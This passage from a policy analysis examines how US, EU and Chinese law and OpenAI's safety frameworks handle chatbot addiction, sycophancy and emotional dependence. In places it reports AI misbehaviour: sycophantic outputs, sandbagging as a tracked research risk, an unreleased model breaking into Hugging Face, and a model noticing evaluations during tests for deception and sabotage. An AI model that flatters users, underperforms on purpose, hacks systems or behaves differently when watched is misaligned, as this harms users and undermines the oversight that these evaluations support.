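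The penalties don't depend on a diagnosis either. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted a misleading advertisement shown to 10,000 parents as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million. Florida also claims that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent. The state could prove that from the company's records even if no child had been harmed.

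### Addiction as an injury in Florida's complaint

Florida nevertheless alleges a contested condition. The state's Attorney General lists "behavioral addiction" in teenagers as a separate injury, alongside self-harm and cognitive decline, in claims for defective design, failure to warn and fraud. The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the "risk of addiction" from consumers. Hiding a risk misleads people only if the risk is real, so this part of the deception claim requires evidence that ChatGPT can be addictive.

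The evidence in Florida's complaint is thin. The state relies on a Drexel University study that found all six components of Griffiths's addiction model in teenagers' online posts about their use of AI chatbots. This study has the same limits as Shen and colleagues' study of Reddit posts. Florida also quotes an addiction treatment website on dopamine, which is weaker evidence than the brain-imaging studies that the social media plaintiffs' experts used.

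Florida then says that the study of teenagers "corroborates" the MIT Media Lab's trial of ChatGPT, in which people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent. But the trial recruited only adults, who largely chose how long to talk. The complaint also omits that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect.

Florida may still have good reasons to allege addiction. A case built only on deaths and hospitalizations would leave out most teenagers who struggle with a chatbot. An allegation of addiction also supports an order to change the features that keep people talking, whereas an allegation of false advertising might only lead OpenAI to change its advertisements. But the state could pursue much the same order with less risk through its unfairness claim, which accuses OpenAI of including features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". To prove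 that claim, Florida would need evidence that the features keep teenagers talking when they want to stop and that this harms their sleep, schoolwork or friendships. It would not need to persuade a jury that psychiatrists should call the result an addiction.

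## Laws that define the harm or avoid defining it

Legislators can decide in advance when a company owes its users a duty. New York and California restrict what they call an "addictive feed" on social media. Both states also require set procedures from the operators of companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. China goes further and gives companies duties once a user shows signs of dependence.

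| Law | What triggers the duty | Main duty | Who must identify a dependent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | A feed ranked with data about the user | Get a parent's consent before showing it to a minor | Nobody |
| California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts, or a minor's long session | Refer the user to crisis services; remind the minor to take a break | Nobody |
| New York's companion law | Suicidal thoughts, or anyone's long session | Refer the user to crisis services; repeat that the companion is not human | Nobody |
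| China's rules on human-like AI | Signs of dependence, or two hours' continuous use | Remind the user that the chatbot is an AI, or to watch the time | The provider |

### What "addictive" means in the feed laws

The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* legally defines an "addictive feed" as any part of a site or app that recommends, selects or prioritises media from users based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Search results and private messages are exempt. So are posts from accounts the user has subscribed to, provided the platform does not use other personal data to rank them.

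A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed, or to send notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues the necessary rules.

This definition of "addictive" does not mention compulsion, distress or impairment, and companies would have the same duties if legislators replaced the word with "personalised" throughout. A platform cannot escape those duties by proving that its feed addicts nobody, and the attorney general does not have to show that any child is addicted to enforce the act. The act is vaguer about age. Platforms must apply the restrictions unless they have used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to establish that a user is not a minor, and Tech Policy Press'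 *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act* lists that phrase among the issues the rules have to clarify.

New York's definition of an addictive feed applies only when a platform uses personal data to choose what a user sees next. A 15-year-old who scrolls until 3 a.m. through her friends' posts in chronological order does not have an addictive feed under this definition, but one who spends ten minutes on chemistry videos picked from his viewing history does. K.G.M. blamed infinite scroll and autoplay for her injuries, but the definition covers those features only when the platform also uses personal data in this way. It would also exclude most chatbots, because a chatbot's reply is not media that other users have shared.

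Supporters can answer that laws often use a rough proxy. A speed limit applies to careful drivers as well as reckless ones, and police can enforce it without proving that anyone was in danger. Similarly, engineers can tell from a platform's code whether it ranks posts with personal data, but not whether a given child will lose control of their use. This is a good argument for having a clear rule but a weaker one for this particular rule, because researchers know far more about how speed affects road deaths than about how personalised ranking affects addiction.

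The evidence may still matter when a company challenges the law. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, uses a similar definition, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block it under the First Amendment. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in place but blocked a provision on hiding the number of "likes" from minors. The court reasoned that whether a feed's algorithm is protected expression depends on how the algorithm works, and NetChoice had not shown how the algorithms work for platforms in general.

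If a court later decides that some feeds are protected speech, California will need evidence of how they affect minors to justify restricting them. Legislators made the law easier to enforce by leaving the condition undefined, but they may only have postponed the dispute over whether the harm is real.

A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for All Act*, defines an addictive feed differently, as "a regularly updated stream of algorithmic recommendations". If it passed, "addictive feed" would have two meanings in New York law.

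The European Union does not define an addictive feature. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to their users' physical and mental well-being. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok rejected the finding.

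TikTok could reasonably object that the act does not specify how much night-time use is compulsive. But the company holds the data and can run the experiments, so the EU's approach requires the party best able to measure the harm to do so. A platform that has never studied the question cannot use the lack of evidence as a defense, because failing to assess the risk is itself a violation. The Commission would still have to explain why it treats its indicators as signs of compulsion, since a teenager may open an app forty times a day just to answer messages.

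### What California left out of SB 243

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours.

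An earlier version of the bill addressed addiction directly. One analysis for the California Legislature says this version would have prohibited reward systems that foster "addictive engagement" and required regular audits by independent third parties. The ban was aimed at rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, as on a slot machine. The final law contains neither the ban nor the audit requirement.

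An auditor could have checked compliance with the ban by examining the reward system, without anyone having to diagnose a user. That would be easy if an app handed out bonus points at random, but much harder if the reward were an unusually affectionate reply, since a chatbot's replies vary anyway. Operators could fairly have complained that they didn't know what the law prohibited. A narrower ban on random points, gifts and unlocked features would have resolved that complaint, but it would not have covered the conversation itself.

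Legislators also changed what operators must report. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes annual counts of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought up suicide with the user. The California Assembly committee's analysis lists the same counts, along with a public summary of each audit. Under the final law, operators count the crisis referrals they issue. The first reports are due on 1 July 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, and the state will post the data online.

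The number of referrals depends heavily on how well an operator detects users at risk. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal thoughts in a year, and each operator refers a user at most once.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk users detected | 90% | 30% |
| At-risk users referred | 1,350 | 450 |
| Other users referred by mistake | about 1,000 | about 100 |
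| Referrals reported | about 2,350 | about 550 |

Operator B reports less than a quarter as many referrals as Operator A and could present itself as the safer company, although it missed 1,050 people and Operator A missed 150. The discarded count of detections would have had the same flaw. The count of times a chatbot raised suicide was more useful because it measured what the product did, and an outside auditor could have checked it against a sample of conversations.

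The final law does address measurement in one sentence, which requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Suicidal ideation suits such a requirement better than chatbot addiction does, because clinicians already have validated interviews for it, such as the Columbia scale. But those interviews consist of direct questions, and a chatbot operator mostly has messages that people wrote for other reasons. On Messick's account of validity, evidence that the questions work in a clinic doesn't show that a program that scans chats works. An operator could have its chatbot ask the validated questions whenever a message looks worrying, but it would still need to test how many worrying messages it misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators may have to monitor conversations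 and keep sensitive mental health information to do any of this.

A company could fully comply with SB 243 without helping anyone. If the law had been in force and had applied to ChatGPT, each of the 100 or more messages that OpenAI says directed Adam Raine to seek help might have counted as a referral. The company's report would not show whether a referred user called a helpline or what the chatbot wrote next.

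The usual defence of California's SB 243 is that lawsuits will make companies care about results. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions*, Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that California lets companies choose how to reduce the risks, knowing they will be liable if something goes wrong. The liability in the text quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* is narrower. It lets people sue if they were injured "as a result of a violation", so an operator that followed its protocol would have a defence to a claim under SB 243 even if the user died. The family could still sue for negligence, as families did before the law existed, and could compare the company's conduct with its published protocol.

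New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts. Operators must tell users at the start of a session and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law defines an AI companion as software that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Singer and Sheehan point out that it is unclear whether either state's law covers general chatbots that people use for company.

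The Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that both American laws treat a user's relationship with a chatbot as the user's own choice and intervene only at extremes such as suicide. That description fits the final version of SB 243 well, but it fits the earlier version less well because that version's ban on addictive rewards would have restricted the relationship long before anyone was suicidal.

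### Dependence as a legal trigger in China

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services such as customer service, work assistants and education if these don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

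Three articles of the measures deal with dependence, according to the full Japanese translation published by City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence and forbids them to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Article 18 requires a provider that finds a user tending towards excessive dependence or addiction to remind that user, for example with a pop-up, that the replies come from an AI. The provider must also remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use.

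Article 8 assumes that sycophancy produces dependence and that dependence harms relationships. Read strictly, it requires something close to functional impairment, so it would not cover someone who adores a chatbot but still sees their friends. Article 18 requires much less, because a "tendency" is enough.

None of the articles defines dependence or explains how a provider should detect it. Article 11 of the draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting their privacy, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The final measures drop the explicit duty to assess, along with a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user clearly raises suicide.

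The change gives providers an incentive to search less carefully for dependent users, because they have to show the pop-up only when they find one. Article 10 limits this, since a company that never looks for dependence would struggle to claim that it can warn people about it. But a crude detector might satisfy both articles. The safety assessments that large providers must file cover how well a provider identifies users in extreme situations, but they do not list the accuracy of dependence detectors among their main topics.

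A technical standard may eventually fill the gap. Singer and Sheehan report that China often leaves definitions to such standards, and that the committee responsible had asked for submissions on this one by February 2026. They describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a chatbot would count as engaged in "emotional interaction" if it met two of three criteria: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. Engineers could test all three without examining any user. But the criteria would determine only which chatbots the rules cover, and a provider would still have to decide which of its users are dependent.

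For now, providers must choose their own method, such as counting hours, running a classifier over conversations, or giving users a questionnaire. All three have the weaknesses researchers have found in studies of ChatGPT. The two-hour rule avoids the problem, but like the daily cap Meta accepted in its settlement with the states, it applies whether or not the use does any harm.

This vagueness matters little for the pop-ups, which only tell a wrongly flagged user something she already knows. The penalties for breaking Article 8 are more serious. Authorities can order a provider to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. A large technology company can easily afford these fines, but having to stop the service would hurt it, so such an order ought to rest on much better evidence of dependence.

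Several companies closed their companion services before the rules could be tested. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao among the platforms that suspended their "AI agent" features. The blogger Kieran Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that the term here meant characters that users had built or befriended, not software that carries out tasks.

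The rules ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but adults also lost services that the law still allowed them to use. The Associated Press article *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after he disappeared. Her grief could be a sign of the dependence the rules are meant to prevent, or the ordinary pain of losing something she loved. The companies did not have to decide which it was, and they have a reason not to try, because their duty is vague and breaching it can lead to closure.

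Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek comfort from AI companions. This is a serious point, because closing a service does not relieve its users' loneliness. Defenders of the rules reply that waiting is also harmful, especially to children. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. Agreement with one statement is weak evidence of dependence, since a teenager might give that answer after a quarrel. The survey therefore better supports the ban on selling virtual partners to minors, which a provider can obey without judging anyone's state of mind, than the duties that depend on identifying addicted users.

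The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin also want clearer concepts. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) proposes combining a general definition of the services covered with a list of examples. It also proposes considering a user's mental condition, among other factors, when identifying vulnerable groups. This would target protection more accurately than using age, but it would also require companies to collect accurate evidence about users' mental health.

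### The attorneys general define the outputs

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They demanded action against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter creates no new law, but it warns that failing to add safeguards may violate existing laws on defective products, unfair practices and children's privacy.

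The Attorneys General (2025) define both terms by what a chatbot writes. Sycophancy occurs when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by validating doubts, fuelling anger or "reinforcing negative emotions in ways that were not intended". The examples repeat OpenAI's description of its withdrawn GPT-4o update. OpenAI was describing an accident, so the words "not intended" fit badly if a company has deliberately trained its chatbot to flatter people.

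A delusional output is one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and the term includes "anthropomorphic outputs". This definition has little to do with delusions. A chatbot that gives the wrong departure time for a train has produced a delusional output, even if the passenger checks the timetable and forms no delusion. An AI tutor that writes "I'm glad that helped" arguably has too. The definition is so broad that any company's chatbot produces delusional outputs every day, and counting them would reveal almost nothing about psychosis.

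The attorneys general could respond that they limited several of their 16 demands to potentially harmful outputs, and that testers can examine a chatbot's reply without diagnosing the person who received it. That is an advantage over China's approach, but it leaves companies to decide which false or flattering replies are harmful, and most of the demands depend on that decision. Companies are supposed to test for such outputs before release, publish the results, log incidents, notify exposed users and recall a product if they cannot stop the dangerous outputs. A company that counted only replies encouraging suicide would notify very few people, while one that counted every unwarranted compliment would have to notify nearly everybody, and users would soon ignore the notices.

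Other demands need no definition of harm. The letter asks companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, name executives responsible for these outputs, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval. An auditor could check whether a company had done these things even if psychiatrists never agreed on a name for the users' condition.

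States soon took stronger action. A coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents in June 2026, as Moon reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026). Nine states have sued the company over harm to its users, and six of them had signed the letter. However, a court can decide the suits under existing laws without adopting the letter's definition of a delusional output.

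## Which harms AI companies test for

The attorneys general asked companies to test chatbots for harmful outputs before release. AI companies already test new models for some dangers, and they largely decide for themselves which results could delay a launch. If they skip the harms that researchers disagree about, a dispute over construct validity can protect a company long before any case reaches court. OpenAI has published enough of its rules and results to check whether it skips these harms, although other companies may choose differently.

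### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. OpenAI tests its most advanced models in each category before release. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them even during development.

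A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category. The table's last column applies them to emotional dependence as an example.

| Criterion | What it requires | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the AI's abilities to severe harm | Partly: it is easier to describe a path to one suicide than to thousands |
| Measurable | Tests of the model that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful: existing tests show what a chatbot writes, not what happens to users |
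| Severe | A realistic way for the harm to reach the scale above | Only if separate cases count together |
| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 could not produce at the same scale or cost | Arguably: few people then had a chatbot that conversed this well |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly undo | Mostly not: dependence builds up over weeks and some users recover, though a death is final |

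The second criterion in effect requires construct validity, meaning that a test score has to track the danger itself. Emotional dependence would not easily meet this criterion, but it fails the last one more clearly.

Harms that happen one at a time could still add up to OpenAI's severity threshold. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which is 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Nobody knows how often the chatbot contributes to a death or grave injury among them, but if it did so for one in every 500, the total would be 2,400.

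### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI also tracked persuasion, the category closest to the psychological harms alleged in the lawsuits, until April 2025. It said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say that persuasion was impossible to measure. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the same passage it mentioned its research on emotional well-being.

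Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models for persuasion risks. According to their headline, the company no longer saw mass manipulation as "a critical risk". Persuasion is outside the framework's tracked categories, so it cannot hold back a release, although OpenAI had not called it harmless.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A harm that nobody has measured cannot become a tracked category, and a company has less reason to develop measures for a harm it does not track, so the harm may stay unmeasured.

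OpenAI partly avoids the circle with a second list of "research categories", risks that do not yet meet its criteria but for which it promises to develop better tests. Nuclear weapons are on this list, partly because nobody can fully study the risk without access to classified information. The list also includes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Since the list includes risks that are very hard to measure, OpenAI could have moved persuasion there too. It did not, which suggests that severity, its stated reason, mattered more than measurement.

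That reason is open to challenge. A campaign that provoked a war could easily kill thousands of people, and those it had persuaded might not want its effects undone.

Emotional dependence fits the framework badly for another reason. OpenAI's tests in the tracked categories estimate the most a model could do for someone trying to misuse it. Its safeguards mainly address malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. But a lonely man who talks all night to a chatbot may become dependent on it even though he isn't misusing it and it is working as designed.

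### When a result can delay a release

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes two developments that had raised the company's concern. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

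*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required new monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, but still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

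A result in a tracked category can therefore slow OpenAI down at significant expense. But the company still has a lot of discretion because its leadership makes the final decision. Under certain conditions, the framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them.

### Harmful manipulation and the EU Code

Persuasion has since reappeared under the name "harmful manipulation". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes it among four risks in a sample safety framework based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

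OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and a California law, covers the same four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and influence operations as examples.

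Because of the law, OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk. For each of the other three risks on its list, the company describes tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed an acceptable level, but without tiers it is unclear how much manipulation would be unacceptable.

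OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, whose success depends on who runs them and how many fake accounts they have, but less convincing for a chatbot's effect on one person in conversation. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can study such effects by randomly assigning people to different versions of a model. OpenAI also wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory, so the novelty of the field does not fully explain the missing tiers.

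Emotional dependence probably falls outside this framework too. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for leaving may distort her behaviour, but OpenAI's examples all concern campaigns to sway the public or undermine democracy. The framework's numerical example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than thousands of deaths, but a hundred separate suicides would not meet it because they are not a single incident.

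### Tests of emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI does test for emotional reliance, outside both frameworks. It introduced tests of emotional reliance and of responses to delusions and mania in October 2025, and had to run them on its August model, which was already in use. In November, with GPT-5.1, it made both kinds of test part of its safety review before release.

The tests have become more realistic since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. It describes tests in which a simulated user keeps pressing the model and the conversation depends on the model's replies. OpenAI scores every reply in these tests, but only the last one in its standard tests. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 6 August, with the model it replaced for some users, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

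| Test | Acceptable replies, GPT-5.5 Instant | Acceptable replies, GPT-5.6 Sol | Change in bad replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | From 9 to 19 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | From 11 to 39 |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | From 33 to 99 |

The rate of bad replies about self-harm tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but still released the model. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

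One argument for that decision is that OpenAI built the tests from situations its models handled badly, so live experiments are a better guide to ordinary use. Another is that the new model did better on self-harm than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 85.2 per cent. But OpenAI gives no figures for the live experiments, and conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small experiment could miss even a tripling.

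After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block a launch if other evidence suggested a problem, even when A/B tests looked good. The release seems inconsistent with that promise, although the 2026 experiments were more relevant than the 2025 A/B test because they measured undesirable replies as well as whether users liked the model.

Bad replies on the emotional reliance test also more than tripled, yet OpenAI called the results "largely comparable" except on self-harm. A difference that large can be statistically insignificant only if the test provides little information. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 240 independent replies from each model would have been enough to detect it. Replies within one conversation are not independent, so the test may have included far more than 240 replies from each model and still have been too weak to detect the difference.

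Scoring each reply separately also makes failures look rarer than they might to a user. Suppose a conversation has 20 replies, each with the same independent chance of being bad. About 20 per cent of such conversations would contain at least one bad reply at the older model's rate for emotional reliance, and about 55 per cent would at the newer model's rate. The true shares are probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations.

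The simulated conversations were still an improvement on the older method. The two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's standard self-harm test (93.7 and 93.4 per cent), so a company that ran only that test would have missed the decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated tests and on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. These gains may not fully carry over to real users if Astra can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model could think. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, so the rate could be quite different in a simulated conversation with a distressed user.

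### What decides which harms count

Comparing four harms helps to separate the possible explanations for OpenAI's choices.

| Harm | Do experts dispute that the harm is real? | Does OpenAI test for it before release? | Can a result stop a release under the Preparedness Framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | No | Yes | No |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | Yes, since late 2025 | No |
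| Mass persuasion | Partly | No longer a tracked category | No |

Companies can test for a harm before experts agree on what it is. OpenAI, for example, tests for emotional dependence. When it began, neither diagnostic manual listed the condition in chatbot users, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted disagreed about roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's answers.

Severity is also a better explanation for the weak consequences than disagreement among experts. The framework can stop a release only when the risk is a disaster, and OpenAI does not put the suicides of individual users in that category. Experts do not dispute that suicide is real, and clinicians have validated interviews for assessing suicidal thoughts, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after its self-harm score fell.

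Press attention and lawsuits may explain why OpenAI tests for emotional dependence. Severity does not explain it, since OpenAI's scale ranks that harm no higher than persuasion. By October 2025, newspapers had been reporting on "AI psychosis" for months, and a judge had allowed Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI to proceed. When OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, the technology newsletter Platformer connected them with the sycophancy ChatGPT had shown that April. OpenAI first published tests for users under 18 in August 2026, two months after Florida sued the company.

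The timing does not prove that OpenAI was reacting to bad publicity. OpenAI published its research with MIT on emotional dependence in March 2025, before most of the coverage, and says it was already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. A company might also respond to news reports and lawsuits either because it fears a jury or because it has learned from them that its users are in trouble, and it would probably start testing at about the same time in either case.

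Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. A strict limit on emotional reliance could lose OpenAI more users than a strict limit on help with biological weapons, because many customers enjoy a warm chatbot and few want such help. That would explain why OpenAI tests for emotional reliance but does not let the result stop a release under its framework. However, OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs because of Astra's cyber abilities, and it published the August 2025 model's score of 27 per cent on its mental health test. A company also has a commercial reason to appear responsible, so both strict and lenient testing can look self-interested. If OpenAI delayed a popular model because of a poor score for emotional reliance, that would be stronger evidence against the commercial explanation.

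### Accepted risks have weak measures too

Like tests of emotional dependence, many other tests of language models have doubtful validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading research conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of the 445 benchmarks, 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

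The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. When two of them read the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, not the tests that companies run before a release, so it does not show that OpenAI's tests have the same faults. OpenAI's August card does report which differences are statistically significant.

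The tests in OpenAI's tracked categories are also indirect. For biological weapons, OpenAI checks whether a model can give useful information about five stages of making one, from the first idea to release. A novice could get correct information about every stage from a model and still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies and may supplement them with expert reviews or laboratory studies.

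OpenAI has also misjudged cyberattacks. According to Constantin, it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI responds to doubt differently depending on the risk. Its Frontier Governance Framework says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because the company could not rule this out. It was similarly cautious when it paused work on Astra. But when its measures of a model's self-harm responses conflicted in August 2026, it released the model and kept investigating.

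Equal caution would have meant keeping the older model in place until OpenAI knew which measure was wrong. The company could adopt a rule like that without first settling what emotional dependence is. For example, it could announce that if bad replies double on the self-harm or emotional reliance test, it will delay the release until it has explained the increase. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI would need larger tests so that chance alone did not trigger a delay.
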